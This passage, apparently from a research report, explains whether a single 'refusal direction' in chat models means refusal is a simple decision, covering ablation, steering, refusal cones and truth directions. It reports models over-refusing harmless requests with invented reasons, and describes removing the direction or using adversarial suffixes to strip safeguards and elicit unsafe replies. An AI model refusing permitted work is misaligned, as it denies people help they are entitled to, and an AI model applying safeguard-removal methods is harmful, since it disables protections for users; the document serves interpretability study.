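# Does a Single Refusal Direction Mean That Refusal Is a Simple Decision?

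## What a refusal direction is and why its simplicity is disputed

A refusal direction is a pattern in a chat model's internal activity that governs whether the model declines a request. Chat models are language models trained to answer people in dialogue, and developers want them to be helpful but to refuse some requests. According to *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health support, researchers commonly define a refusal as intentional noncompliance on grounds of safety, policy or context.

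In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) switched refusal off and on in 13 open chat models by changing one direction in each. One might expect a model to need something fairly elaborate to tell harmful requests from ordinary questions, because harmful requests vary so much. JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 such requests, covers ten categories, including fraud, malware, harassment, privacy and disinformation, and the reasons for objecting to a request in one category have little to do with the reasons in another.

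Some readers concluded that refusal is a reflex. Others replied that a direction can represent the result of a complicated decision as easily as the result of a simple one. To judge between these views, we need to know what a direction is, which takes a little arithmetic to explain.

### The residual stream

A chat model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, or list of numbers. The text then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the stream as a shared channel that the model's components read from and write to.

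Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks add to the vector at each position. An attention head moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of a request can include information from a noun in the middle. An MLP block transforms the information already at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token and picks one. It then appends that token to the text and runs again, so a fifty-word refusal takes more than fifty passes.

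Imagine a toy model whose stream holds three numbers at each position, instead of the thousands in a real model. The vector at one position starts as (1, 2, 0). An attention head adds (0, 3, 1) and an MLP block adds (1, 0, 0), which makes it (2, 5, 1).

The choice of token position also matters. Chat models use a template that adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark the start of the reply. Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal signal at these tokens, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything.

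### How a concept can be a direction

A concept may correspond to a direction in the toy stream, meaning a particular mixture of its three numbers, even if none of those numbers means anything alone. In the best-known example, from word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so that step serves as a gender direction.

Difference-in-means is one simple way to find such a direction. Suppose the toy model's average vector just before it replies is (4, 1, 3) over a set of harmful requests and (1, 1, −1) over a set of harmless ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), a direction of length one.

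Projecting a vector onto this direction measures how far the vector extends along it. The recipe is to multiply entry by entry and add up. For the vector (2, 5, 1) that comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The harmful average has a projection of 4.8 and the harmless average one of −0.2, so this request lies slightly on the harmless side of the midpoint. And because the stream is a sum, the projection splits into parts that belong to the components that wrote them:

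| Source | Vector it wrote | Share of the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Initial token vector | (1, 2, 0) | 0.6 |
| Attention head | (0, 3, 1) | 0.8 |
| MLP block | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 |
| Residual stream | (2, 5, 1) | 2.0 |

Real models also rescale the stream between steps, so this accounting is approximate. It still lets researchers ask which parts of a model raise the refusal signal and which lower it.

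The same arithmetic gives two interventions. Directional ablation removes the part of the vector that lies along the direction. Subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) from (2, 5, 1) leaves (0.8, 5, −0.6), whose projection is zero. Whatever the 5 encodes does not change. Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead. Adding 5.0 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), or (3, 0, 4), to (2, 5, 1) gives (5, 5, 5) and raises the projection from 2.0 to 7.0.

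*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong claim, that models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. The strong claim has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak claim has many supporting examples, including sentiment, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places. Latitude is a useful comparison for refusal because a model that represents Lisbon's latitude as a point along a line still has to work out that the text is about Lisbon.

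So the mere existence of a refusal direction is not very surprising. Neel Nanda, who supervised the 2024 work, made this point in a later review of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post that preceded the paper. He wrote that even at the time he had thought it "standard wisdom" that most concepts are single directions.

### Why finding a signal differs from testing it

Much of the evidence about refusal comes from tools that read activations without changing them. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called an SAE feature, and many features respond to something a person can name. *Refusal Register is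 Causally Steerable* (2026) examined the leading features of one component of the refusal signal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google. The features concerned content at an early layer, such as "step-by-step guides" and "chemical reactions", and wording at a late layer, such as "apologies and expressions of regret". Researchers call the earlier stage upstream and the later one downstream.

A probe that detects harm perfectly shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. As Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the property of interest.

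*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a model in which the quantity from which harm was easiest to decode did not drive refusal. That quantity was the step size of a selective scan, an alternative to attention that carries a running memory along the text. When the researchers replaced the step size with a constant, so that it no longer depended on the input, the refusal rate went from 91.7% to 95.8%, a difference of one out of 24 test generations.

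A causal test changes the activation and measures the effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) sets two conditions for a direction to mediate an effect. First, projections onto the direction must separate the two classes of input, which is all a probe tests. Second, moving an input's projection to the value typical of the other class must change the output in the same way as changing the input itself would.

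Causal tests can also mislead. Removing a signal may change nothing because the model holds a second copy of it elsewhere, and adding a vector may work by a route that the model does not normally use. Papers vary in how cautiously they interpret these tests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds and removes refusal directions much as Arditi and colleagues do, but treats the results as evidence that a direction is relevant and does not claim causal mediation.

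### The two readings

On the reflex reading, refusal is a fixed response to a few cues, with little weighing of the request. The most familiar reason to believe this is over-refusal, where models refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to "triggers", linguistic cues in the harmful examples used for safety training that remain after the openly harmful words are deleted. In the studied models' internal representations, harmless queries that the models refused were closer to these triggers than those they answered.

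*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) presents a more interesting version of the view that refusal is simple, in which the model understands a great deal but its refusal mechanism uses little of that knowledge. In OLMo-3, an open model with publicly released intermediate training stages, the capacity to represent moral content formed during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The refusal mechanism formed later. In causal tests, it used a narrow harm signal and did not use most of the moral content that the model relied on to judge whether an act was wrong.

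The reasons a model gives for refusing are also weak evidence about whether refusal is a simple decision. After Arditi and colleagues steered one model towards refusal, it declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi later agreed with a reader that such explanations are often rationalisations with little connection to the real cause.

On the output-channel reading, the ablation results are correct but don't show that refusal is a simple decision. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short research post on a small Gemma model, states this reading most clearly and describes three stages. Early and middle layers compute whether the request calls for a refusal. Middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and attention heads spread it across token positions. Later layers read the signal and, if it is strong enough, produce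 the text of a refusal. On this account, the direction is a bottleneck that all upstream influence has to pass through, so ablating it stops refusal however much computation came before it.

Both readings therefore predict that removing the direction will stop refusals, so that result alone cannot favour either. Reblitz-Richardson, whose findings lean towards the reflex reading, acknowledges at the outset that the ease of removing refusal leaves open what the decision was based on. An output channel can carry the result of either a crude word filter or a careful assessment, so anyone who believes there is a rich upstream computation still has to find it.

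In this report, refusal is reflex-like to the extent that a small set of cues triggers it and the rest of the request makes no difference, just as a tap below the kneecap produces a kick no matter who holds the hammer or why. Researchers can test for this by keeping the cues the same and changing the facts that determine whether the request is harmful. If refusal is purely a reflex, the model will respond the same way both times.

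### Three senses of "simple"

Part of the dispute comes from the word "simple", which can describe the output of a decision, the rule behind it, or the process that carries it out. The rest of this report covers each meaning.

A decision has a simple output if a single number determines it, however complex the process that produces the number. A bank's lending system may end in one score, whether that score comes from one blacklist or from four hundred variables. Refusal may not be simple even in this limited sense. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals due to lack of knowledge with refusals for safety reasons and estimated a specific direction for each. On a matched pair of prompts, adding the knowledge direction made the model talk more about what it could not know, while adding the safety direction made it talk more about safety.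 If this result holds more widely, one number might determine whether a model refuses while others shape the kind of refusal.

A rule can be called simple if it uses few cues and no cue changes the weight of another. Under such a rule, the word "kill" adds the same amount to the refusal score whether the question is about killing a neighbour or a frozen computer program. Under a rule with interactions, the weight of "kill" depends on what is being killed. This sense of "simple" is the closest to what most people mean when they call refusal a reflex, and it doesn't depend on the size of the final score.

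A process is simple if it consists of one quick pass with no reconsideration. The early evidence on whether refusal fits this description is mixed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found that the outcome appeared largely fixed at the very start of the reasoning. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), researchers added a harm direction to a multilingual model. When they added it during a single pass, the effect faded within about two layers, but when they added it throughout the whole generation, it produced refusals. Reasoning before answering can also change the result. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), the chat version of Llama-2-7B, now an old model, answered 86% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, and 94% once the prompt told it to reason first.

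A refusal can be simple in one sense but not in another. A model could write three paragraphs of deliberation and then refuse because of one word, or it could combine a dozen interacting features in a single pass without revisiting the question.

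## What removing or adding the direction shows, and what it leaves open

Before looking for a direction, Arditi and colleagues, who wrote *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, looked for the refusal circuit, meaning the attention heads and neurons that work together to produce a refusal. One standard method is to run a model on two prompts, copy one component's activity from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes. This gave them the rough outline of a circuit but not much understanding of refusal. In retrospect, they thought this made sense, because models learn to refuse during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and other research suggested that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing circuits.

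The researchers then shifted from asking which components matter to asking what the components produce. They now hypothesized that many different harmful requests all give rise to one intermediate feature, and that once this feature is present the model writes in a sort of "should refuse" mode. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and injecting it should cause them.

Because of the change of plan, the result explains only part of how a request leads to a refusal. A feature that passes both tests is one step in that process, whereas a complete circuit would have explained all of it. One limitation listed in the post is that the team did not fully understand how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how it turns the direction into the text of a refusal.

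### The two interventions

The 13 chat models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. For each model, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At a given layer and token position, they calculated the difference-in-means:

r = (average over harmful instructions) − (average over harmless instructions)

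Writing r̂ for the same vector scaled to length one, directional ablation replaces every activation x with

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ · x is the projection of x onto the direction. Steering towards refusal replaces x with x + r. Since r is the whole gap between the two averages, adding it moves a typical harmless prompt to about where a typical harmful one lies along the direction.

They tested ablation on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and steering on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They scored each reply separately on whether it contained a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and on whether another model, Llama Guard 2, classified its content as safe.

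Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and produced unsafe replies, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share judged safe from 97% to 15%.

Those last two figures differ because a reply can be safe without being a refusal. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B with the direction removed did not refuse. It cheerfully offered to help, then correctly explained that the Earth is roughly spherical.

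Without steering, Gemma 7B lists flexibility, strength and reduced back pain as benefits of yoga. When steered, it declined to list any benefits and invented a danger related to the topic, warning about poses that strain the body. Its reason made less sense when it was asked for a list of present continuous verbs, which it called "illegal and unethical".

### What changed besides refusal

If ablation had simply damaged the models, we could learn little from a fall in refusals. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran standard tests of general ability on each model with and without the direction. Most scores barely moved, with an average fall of less than one percentage point. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on school mathematics problems.

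With the direction removed, however, all 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unmodified Llama-3 8B replied that there is no conclusive evidence that they are. With the direction removed, it said there was no definitive proof but then listed reasons why a government might hide the truth. So the direction appears to affect how far a model goes along with a dubious premise, as well as whether it refuses.

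Two smaller checks on Llama-3 8B help to show what ablation changes. In the first, the ablated model repeated the sentence "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to, so ablation does not merely stop the model from producing certain words. In the second, when asked which of five requests it should accept, the ablated model accepted the same two as the ordinary model and rejected the same three, including one for a violent manifesto, but its reasons were muddled. It rejected one dangerous request because, it said, the request was factual and did not call for a creative response.

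In this single example, the ablated model could still sort harmful requests from harmless ones when asked, so at least some of the relevant knowledge had survived. Reblitz-Richardson later measured the same pattern more carefully in OLMo-3. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate on his test set from 25% to zero, while accuracy at judging whether acts were right or wrong fell from 75% to 73%.

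### How the choice of direction shapes the result

Difference-in-means gives one candidate direction for every combination of layer and template token, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested them all on a separate validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the candidate whose removal reduced refusal most, provided that adding it caused refusal and removing it hardly changed the model's output on harmless prompts. They also excluded the layers closest to the output, where a direction might only control the first word of a stock refusal.

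This is a sensible way to find a direction that controls refusal, and because the test prompts were new, the success on them is not an artefact of the search. The search could also have failed, since a model need not have any single direction that meets all the conditions. The paper presents its result as an existence proof that such a direction exists.

The search selected this direction for its control over refusal, so we cannot infer from that control what the direction represents. The side effects are small partly because the search also rejected candidates that disturbed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

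The validation prompts also make it hard to tell whether the direction represents harm or refusal. The researchers kept harmful instructions that the model was likely to refuse and harmless ones that it was likely to answer. Harmfulness and refusal therefore went together, and a direction that tracked either would have scored well. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty. They use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and write that it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that a person could name.

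They also found some evidence for the "harm" interpretation in base models, the text predictors that exist before fine-tuning. Base models do not refuse harmful requests by default. But when the researchers ran four of them on the same kinds of instruction, the activations on harmful ones aligned with the chat model's refusal direction much as they did in the chat model. This is easier to explain if the direction first represents something like harm and fine-tuning then connects it to refusal. That may not be true of every model. Reblitz-Richardson compared the direction in OLMo-3's base model with the one in the finished model and found a cosine similarity of 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This is about twice what his matched control would give but still low, and he uses it as part of his evidence that OLMo-3's refusal mechanism formed only after pretraining.

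### Why ablation is not a clean cut

If the output-channel reading is right, an ideal experiment would change the model's verdict without changing its assessment of the request. The ablation experiment was less precise. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every token position and in every layer, before and after each MLP block, so the model could never represent it.

Ablation also removes the direction at the stages where the model assesses the request. Suppose an early layer writes a weak signal along the direction in response to the word "poison", and a middle layer uses that signal to select which other words to attend to. Ablation would delete this early signal as well as the final refusal signal. The model would then stop refusing partly because it had assessed the request differently, and we could not tell this from the refusal rate.

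Steering is easier to interpret in one respect, because the researchers added the vector at a single layer, leaving earlier layers unchanged. But they added it at every token position, including the words of the request, so later layers received an altered representation of "yoga" as well as an altered decision about the request. The model may have refused because it represented yoga as dangerous, or the vector may have triggered a refusal, which led the model to describe yoga as dangerous. The refusal rate would be the same in either case.

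The effect on moral judgement seems to depend on the model. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction left moral judgement almost intact. In Llama-3.1 8B, Reblitz-Richardson found that removing it lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to about 60%, whereas removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%. His explanation is that refusal in this model draws on broad moral content and that the model commits to refusing early, so removing the direction also disrupts representations used for moral judgement. In Llama-3.1, at least, the direction does more than carry a finished decision to the output.

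### Changing the signal does not reveal its source

Suppose, though, that the cut were perfectly clean. It would still tell us little about how the model decides. To see why, split the path from request to refusal into two functions:

s = f(request)

refusal = g(s)

Here f stands for all the computation upstream of the refusal signal. It takes the request and returns s, the strength of the signal. Then g takes s and returns a refusal or an answer. Ablating the direction sets s to zero whatever f returned, and steering pushes s so high that its original value stops mattering. The output in both cases depends on g, so these experiments test g thoroughly but leave f almost unconstrained.

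An electrician can disconnect a fire alarm's bell and find that it stays silent, then wire the bell to a battery and find that it rings. These tests show her how the bell works, but not whether the detector responds to smoke or to heat.

For example, two imaginary systems both refuse whenever s is above 0.5. System A has a list of alarming words, including "kill". It sets s to 1 if any of them appears in the request and to 0 otherwise. System B estimates three quantities on a scale from 0 to 1: how severe the possible harm is, how likely the person is to intend it, and how much benefit an answer would bring. It sets s to 1 if the severity multiplied by the likelihood of intent is greater than the benefit, and to 0 otherwise.

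Someone asks for help killing a neighbour. System A finds a listed word and sets s to 1. System B estimates a severity of 0.9, an intent of 0.9 and a benefit of 0.1. Severity times intent is 0.81, which is more than the benefit, so System B also sets s to 1, and both systems refuse. Someone else asks for a cake recipe. System A finds no listed word and System B finds no harm that would outweigh the benefit, so both set s to 0 and answer.

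Now a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program written in Python. System A detects the word "kill" and refuses. System B estimates a severity of 0.1, an intent of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.8. It answers because severity times intent is 0.01, well below the benefit.

| Request | Signal in A | Signal in B | Either system after ablation (s set to 0) | Either system after steering (1 added to s) |
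|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help to kill a neighbour | 1 | 1 | Answers | Refuses |
| A cake recipe | 0 | 0 | Answers | Refuses |
| How to kill a Python process | 1 | 0 | Answers | Refuses |

The last two columns are the same for both systems in every row, so we couldn't tell the systems apart by ablation or steering, however many requests we tested. Yet A is about as simple as a reflex can be, while B weighs three considerations, and the weight it gives to severity depends on its estimate of intent.

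A linear probe trained and tested only on requests like the first two would not distinguish A from B either, because it would separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly in both systems. We can tell A and B apart by how they respond to the third request without any intervention.

The prompts in the original experiments were mostly like the first two rows. The harmful instructions included requests for phishing scams and computer viruses, and the harmless ones included writing a Memorial Day speech and analyzing the syntax of "John loves to swim". Almost any f that a developer would consider releasing, from a short word list to a careful weighing of consequences, would separate these two groups, so the models' success in separating them rules out very few candidates for f.

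The experiments put some limits on f. It must produce the signal by the layer where steering works, so its computation cannot be arbitrarily long within a single pass. It must also respond to requests in all ten JailbreakBench categories. As far as the bottleneck holds, its output on whether to refuse must be a single number.

Another experiment by Arditi and colleagues changes the input instead of the model. It uses adversarial suffixes, which are strings of apparent nonsense that an optimisation program has tuned to make a model answer a harmful request when they are added to the end of it. The researchers ran 128 harmful requests that a small Qwen model refused, each one unchanged, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal signal stayed high with the random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix it dropped to about the level of harmless requests.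 The attention heads that contribute most to the signal also shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix.

This is evidence that f responds to more than the meaning of a request, since the signal changed when the meaning had not. But the evidence comes from one suffix in one small model, and a program had searched for a string that would cause this failure. Such searches can also find inputs that fool systems that do a great deal of computation, so f may still evaluate other requests carefully.

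### What the bottleneck does establish

The output-channel reading can make the ablation result sound trivial. It isn't, because models could have turned out to work in other ways.

The yoga result suggests that the models' later layers don't effectively recheck the decision to refuse. The request was plainly harmless, and the layers after the intervention still had access to its words. An independent check in those layers could have overridden the added signal, but the model refused and gave a reason.

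The ablation results support the same conclusion. Arditi and colleagues let the models write up to 512 tokens per reply, and a model processes its own text as it writes, so a separate check on the output might have stopped a harmful reply after a sentence or two. The large fall in safe replies means that this seldom happened. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because ablation continued throughout the reply and would also have disabled any later check that relied on the same direction. The experiment therefore rules out only an effective check that doesn't depend on that direction.

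The models could also have had several separate safeguards, perhaps one for fraud, one for malware and one for harassment, each with its own way of producing a refusal. Suppose a model had two independent safeguards, each able to stop 90% of harmful requests by itself. If one were disabled, the model would still refuse 90% of the time. Removing the direction cut Llama-3 8B's refusal rate from 95% to 1%, so its safeguards, if it has more than one, must nearly all depend on that direction.

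Refusal may still depend on several separate detectors upstream of the direction. If ten specialised detectors all fed one signal, removing that signal would have the same effect as it would with one general detector. Similarly, a building with ten smoke detectors and one bell falls silent when the bell fails. Removing the signal would disable the safeguard in either case, but a decision that draws on ten detectors is more complicated than one that follows a simple rule.

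Even the claim about shared dependence has exceptions. Llama-2 models have a default system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that tells them to avoid harmful content. On a different benchmark of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 70B with the refusal direction removed produced harmful replies to 62.9% of them without the system prompt, but to only 4.4% with it. So the system prompt triggers some other way of avoiding harmful replies in Llama-2 that does not depend on the direction. The prompt's safety wording cannot fully explain this, because the same text lowered Qwen 7B's rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 may respond more strongly to system prompts of any kind.

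Models that reason in writing before they answer are another exception. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested steering on 100 harmful requests that such models refused, and compared the results with the written reasoning fixed, with no reasoning, and with reasoning the model could rewrite while steered. Keeping the reasoning fixed partly counteracted the change to the activations. To measure the influence of the text alone, the researchers also gave the model, without steering, reasoning it had written while steered towards compliance. They concluded that the residual stream and the written reasoning together carry refusal. These models therefore have a second route to refusal, through readable text. The 13 models in the original study did not reason in this way, but other work, such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, finds several refusal directions even without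 written reasoning.

### The comparison with truth

A direction for truth is a useful comparison because it is clearer what the upstream computation has to do. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama-2 models using simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They found the direction by applying difference-in-means, the method Arditi and colleagues later used for refusal, to true and false statements.

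To test it, they showed a model a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new statement about the meaning of a Spanish word, and had it supply the label. When the new statement was false, they added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the statement. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 meant no change and 1 meant that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction computed from statements about cities and the negations of those statements scored 0.85. Subtracting the direction from the activations for true statements, to make the model call them false, scored 0.97.

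A truth direction learned from geography also changed whether the model labeled statements about Spanish vocabulary true or false. The model can label "carne means meat" correctly only because it has stored what "carne" means, so this result doesn't show that the judgment is simple or that one number is enough to know Spanish. The direction contains no vocabulary. It represents the result of recalling a fact and comparing it with the statement, and an experimenter can reverse that result without changing the stored fact.

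Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out how such a computation could happen in a model small enough to analyse completely. They trained a one-layer toy transformer on sequences of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, where both attributes are correct in true sequences and random in false ones.

After training, the model handles the first pair by adding and subtracting vectors. The subject "capital of France" contributes the recalled answer, Paris, and subtracts itself. The attribute that appears in the text subtracts itself and contributes the subject that it belongs to. If the text contains "Paris", everything cancels:

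(Paris − capital of France) + (capital of France − Paris) = 0

If the text contains "Rome", nothing does:

(Paris − capital of France) + (capital of Italy − Rome)

If each term has length one and is at right angles to the others, the terms cancel completely for the true statement and leave a vector of length 2 for the false one. In the trained model the terms differ in size, so they cancel only partially. A normalisation step then rescales the stream, turning this difference in length into a difference in direction, so that a flat boundary can separate true from false. The paper proves that without this step no such boundary exists at the first attribute.

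During training, the toy model memorised the individual facts quickly, and only much later came to separate true from false along a single direction, which depended on all those memorised facts. If refusal works similarly, a model would first need to learn what poisons, scams and threats are, and the refusal direction would summarise what that knowledge implies about a request.

The comparison shows that refusal could work this way, but not that it does. The truth research also gives reasons not to assume it. Marks and Tegmark found that the smallest Llama-2 model grouped statements comparing two numbers by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty", rather than by whether they were true. The larger models separated true statements from false ones. The same kind of analysis can therefore find a superficial cue in one model and something closer to truth in another.

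A second warning is that a vector can evidently change a model's verdict without tracking what the verdict is about. As a control, Marks and Tegmark computed a direction from text unrelated to facts, contrasting likely final words with unlikely ones. This direction was often bad at telling true statements from false ones, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it scored 0.70 when they used it to switch verdicts from false to true. That was not far below the truth direction's score, and they could not explain why. The same warning applies to a vector that makes a model refuse.

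A single direction also doesn't capture everything that a model represents about truth. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured how often a true statement scores higher than a false one along a single axis, where 50% is chance. In a small Qwen model, the figure was 94% for common facts that the model demonstrably knew and 79% for a set of more obscure ones, of which it could produce about a third. A probe that used the whole activation did better on both, at 99% and 85%. An axis fitted to ordinary statements also got negated ones almost exactly backwards, which fits Bürger and colleagues' earlier finding of a second dimension for whether a statement contains a negation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the direction changes with the layer, the task and the instructions in the prompt, and that it emerges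 in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks.

Researchers can control their examples much more tightly when studying truth than when studying refusal. "The city of Toronto is in Canada" is true and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false, but the sentences differ only in the city's name, which doesn't by itself indicate truth or falsehood. If a direction separates thousands of such pairs, it must depend on what the model knows about cities. The harmful and harmless instructions used to find the refusal direction differ in topic, vocabulary and tone as well as in harm, so a direction that separates them might depend on any of these.

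## Whether refusal really runs through one dimension

Arditi and colleagues looked for one direction that controls refusal and found one in each model. But they kept only the best candidate, so their search could not show whether other directions would have worked too. Refusal may depend on more than a single number if many directions control it.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for a vector with the same effects that Arditi and colleagues had used to choose among their candidates. Removing it should stop refusals and adding it should cause them, with few side effects. But Wollschläger's team started with a random vector and adjusted it step by step, calculating each time which small change would help most.

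Ablating these optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as ablating difference-in-means directions, with milder side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without intervention, 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction removed, and 56.7 with the optimised one removed. Across the models, the optimised directions reduced this loss by about 40% on average. So some of the loss in truthfulness comes from the choice of vector rather than from removing refusal itself.

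The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions. A cone, in their sense, contains every direction that you can make by mixing a few basis directions in amounts that are never negative:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ is zero or more and at least one is above zero

Mixtures of two basis directions at right angles fill a quarter of a plane, and mixtures of three fill a region shaped like the corner of a room. The amounts in a mixture cannot be negative, because a negative amount of a refusal direction pushes towards compliance and could cancel the others. A region is a refusal cone only if all the mixtures work, as well as the basis directions themselves.

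Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked badly for stopping refusals, and in Gemma 2 2B the weakest ones got much worse at five dimensions. Larger Qwen models held up better than smaller ones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 numbers per position in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest. Causing refusals was easier than stopping them, and nearly all the sampled directions could cause them even in the larger cones.

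A cone can arise even if only one quantity decides whether a model refuses. Suppose a toy model has two signals in its stream, a and b, and later layers add them together and refuse if the total is above 6. A harmful request produces (5, 5), which totals 10, and a harmless one produces (1, 1), which totals 2. The table shows the result of removing a direction from the harmful request, and of adding five times that direction to the harmless one.

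| Direction | In the cone? | Harmful request, direction removed | Harmless request, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | Total 5, answers | Total 7, refuses |
| (0, 1) | Yes | Total 5, answers | Total 7, refuses |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Yes | Total 0.2, answers | Total 9, refuses |
| (0.6, −0.8) | No | Total 9.8, refuses | Total 1, answers |

Every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) passes both tests, so this toy model has a two-dimensional refusal cone. But whether the model refuses depends on one number, the total. A cone's dimension measures how many independent ways there are to influence a decision, which can be more than the number of quantities that determine it.

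### When two directions are independent

Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether their directions were separate mechanisms or different ways of controlling the same one. Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Removing one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that point in the model, but a later layer may read the first direction and write along the second. Removing the first would then also weaken the second in later layers.

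They found this happening. They trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one changed how strongly later layers expressed the other. So they proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions r and v meet it if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, r) = cos(x with v ablated, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x with r ablated, v)

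where x is the activation and cos is the cosine similarity. In other words, you can delete either direction throughout the model and the other is still there at its usual strength.

When the researchers added this requirement to the search, they still found several directions that controlled refusal. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last, though all did much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together suppressed refusal further, and removing enough of them suppressed it more than removing the difference-in-means direction did. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers brought no such gain. This contrast is the paper's best evidence that the independent directions capture different things.

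An optimised vector might also work through a mechanism that the model never normally uses. To check, the researchers tuned adversarial suffixes to weaken the first independent direction. The suffixes weakened it, so text alone can change this signal, and the model complied about a third of the time. But the researchers had also tuned the suffixes to produce compliance directly, so we can't attribute all of the compliance to the weakened direction.

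Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. I put less weight on the number of mechanisms than they do, for two reasons. First, they trained every direction on the same target replies, which they had made by removing or adding the difference-in-means direction. All the new directions were therefore trained to reproduce the effect of the old one, a limitation they acknowledge. Second, the independence test checks whether two signals influence each other, but not whether both feed into a common total later. In the toy model, a and b would pass this test, because deleting a does not change b. Deleting both would also lower the total more than deleting one, as in Gemma.

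### Eleven kinds of refusal

All of those directions concern refusals of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. Six kinds concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do, such as transcribing audio or recalling a childhood, and two concern requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. For each kind, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 that don't.

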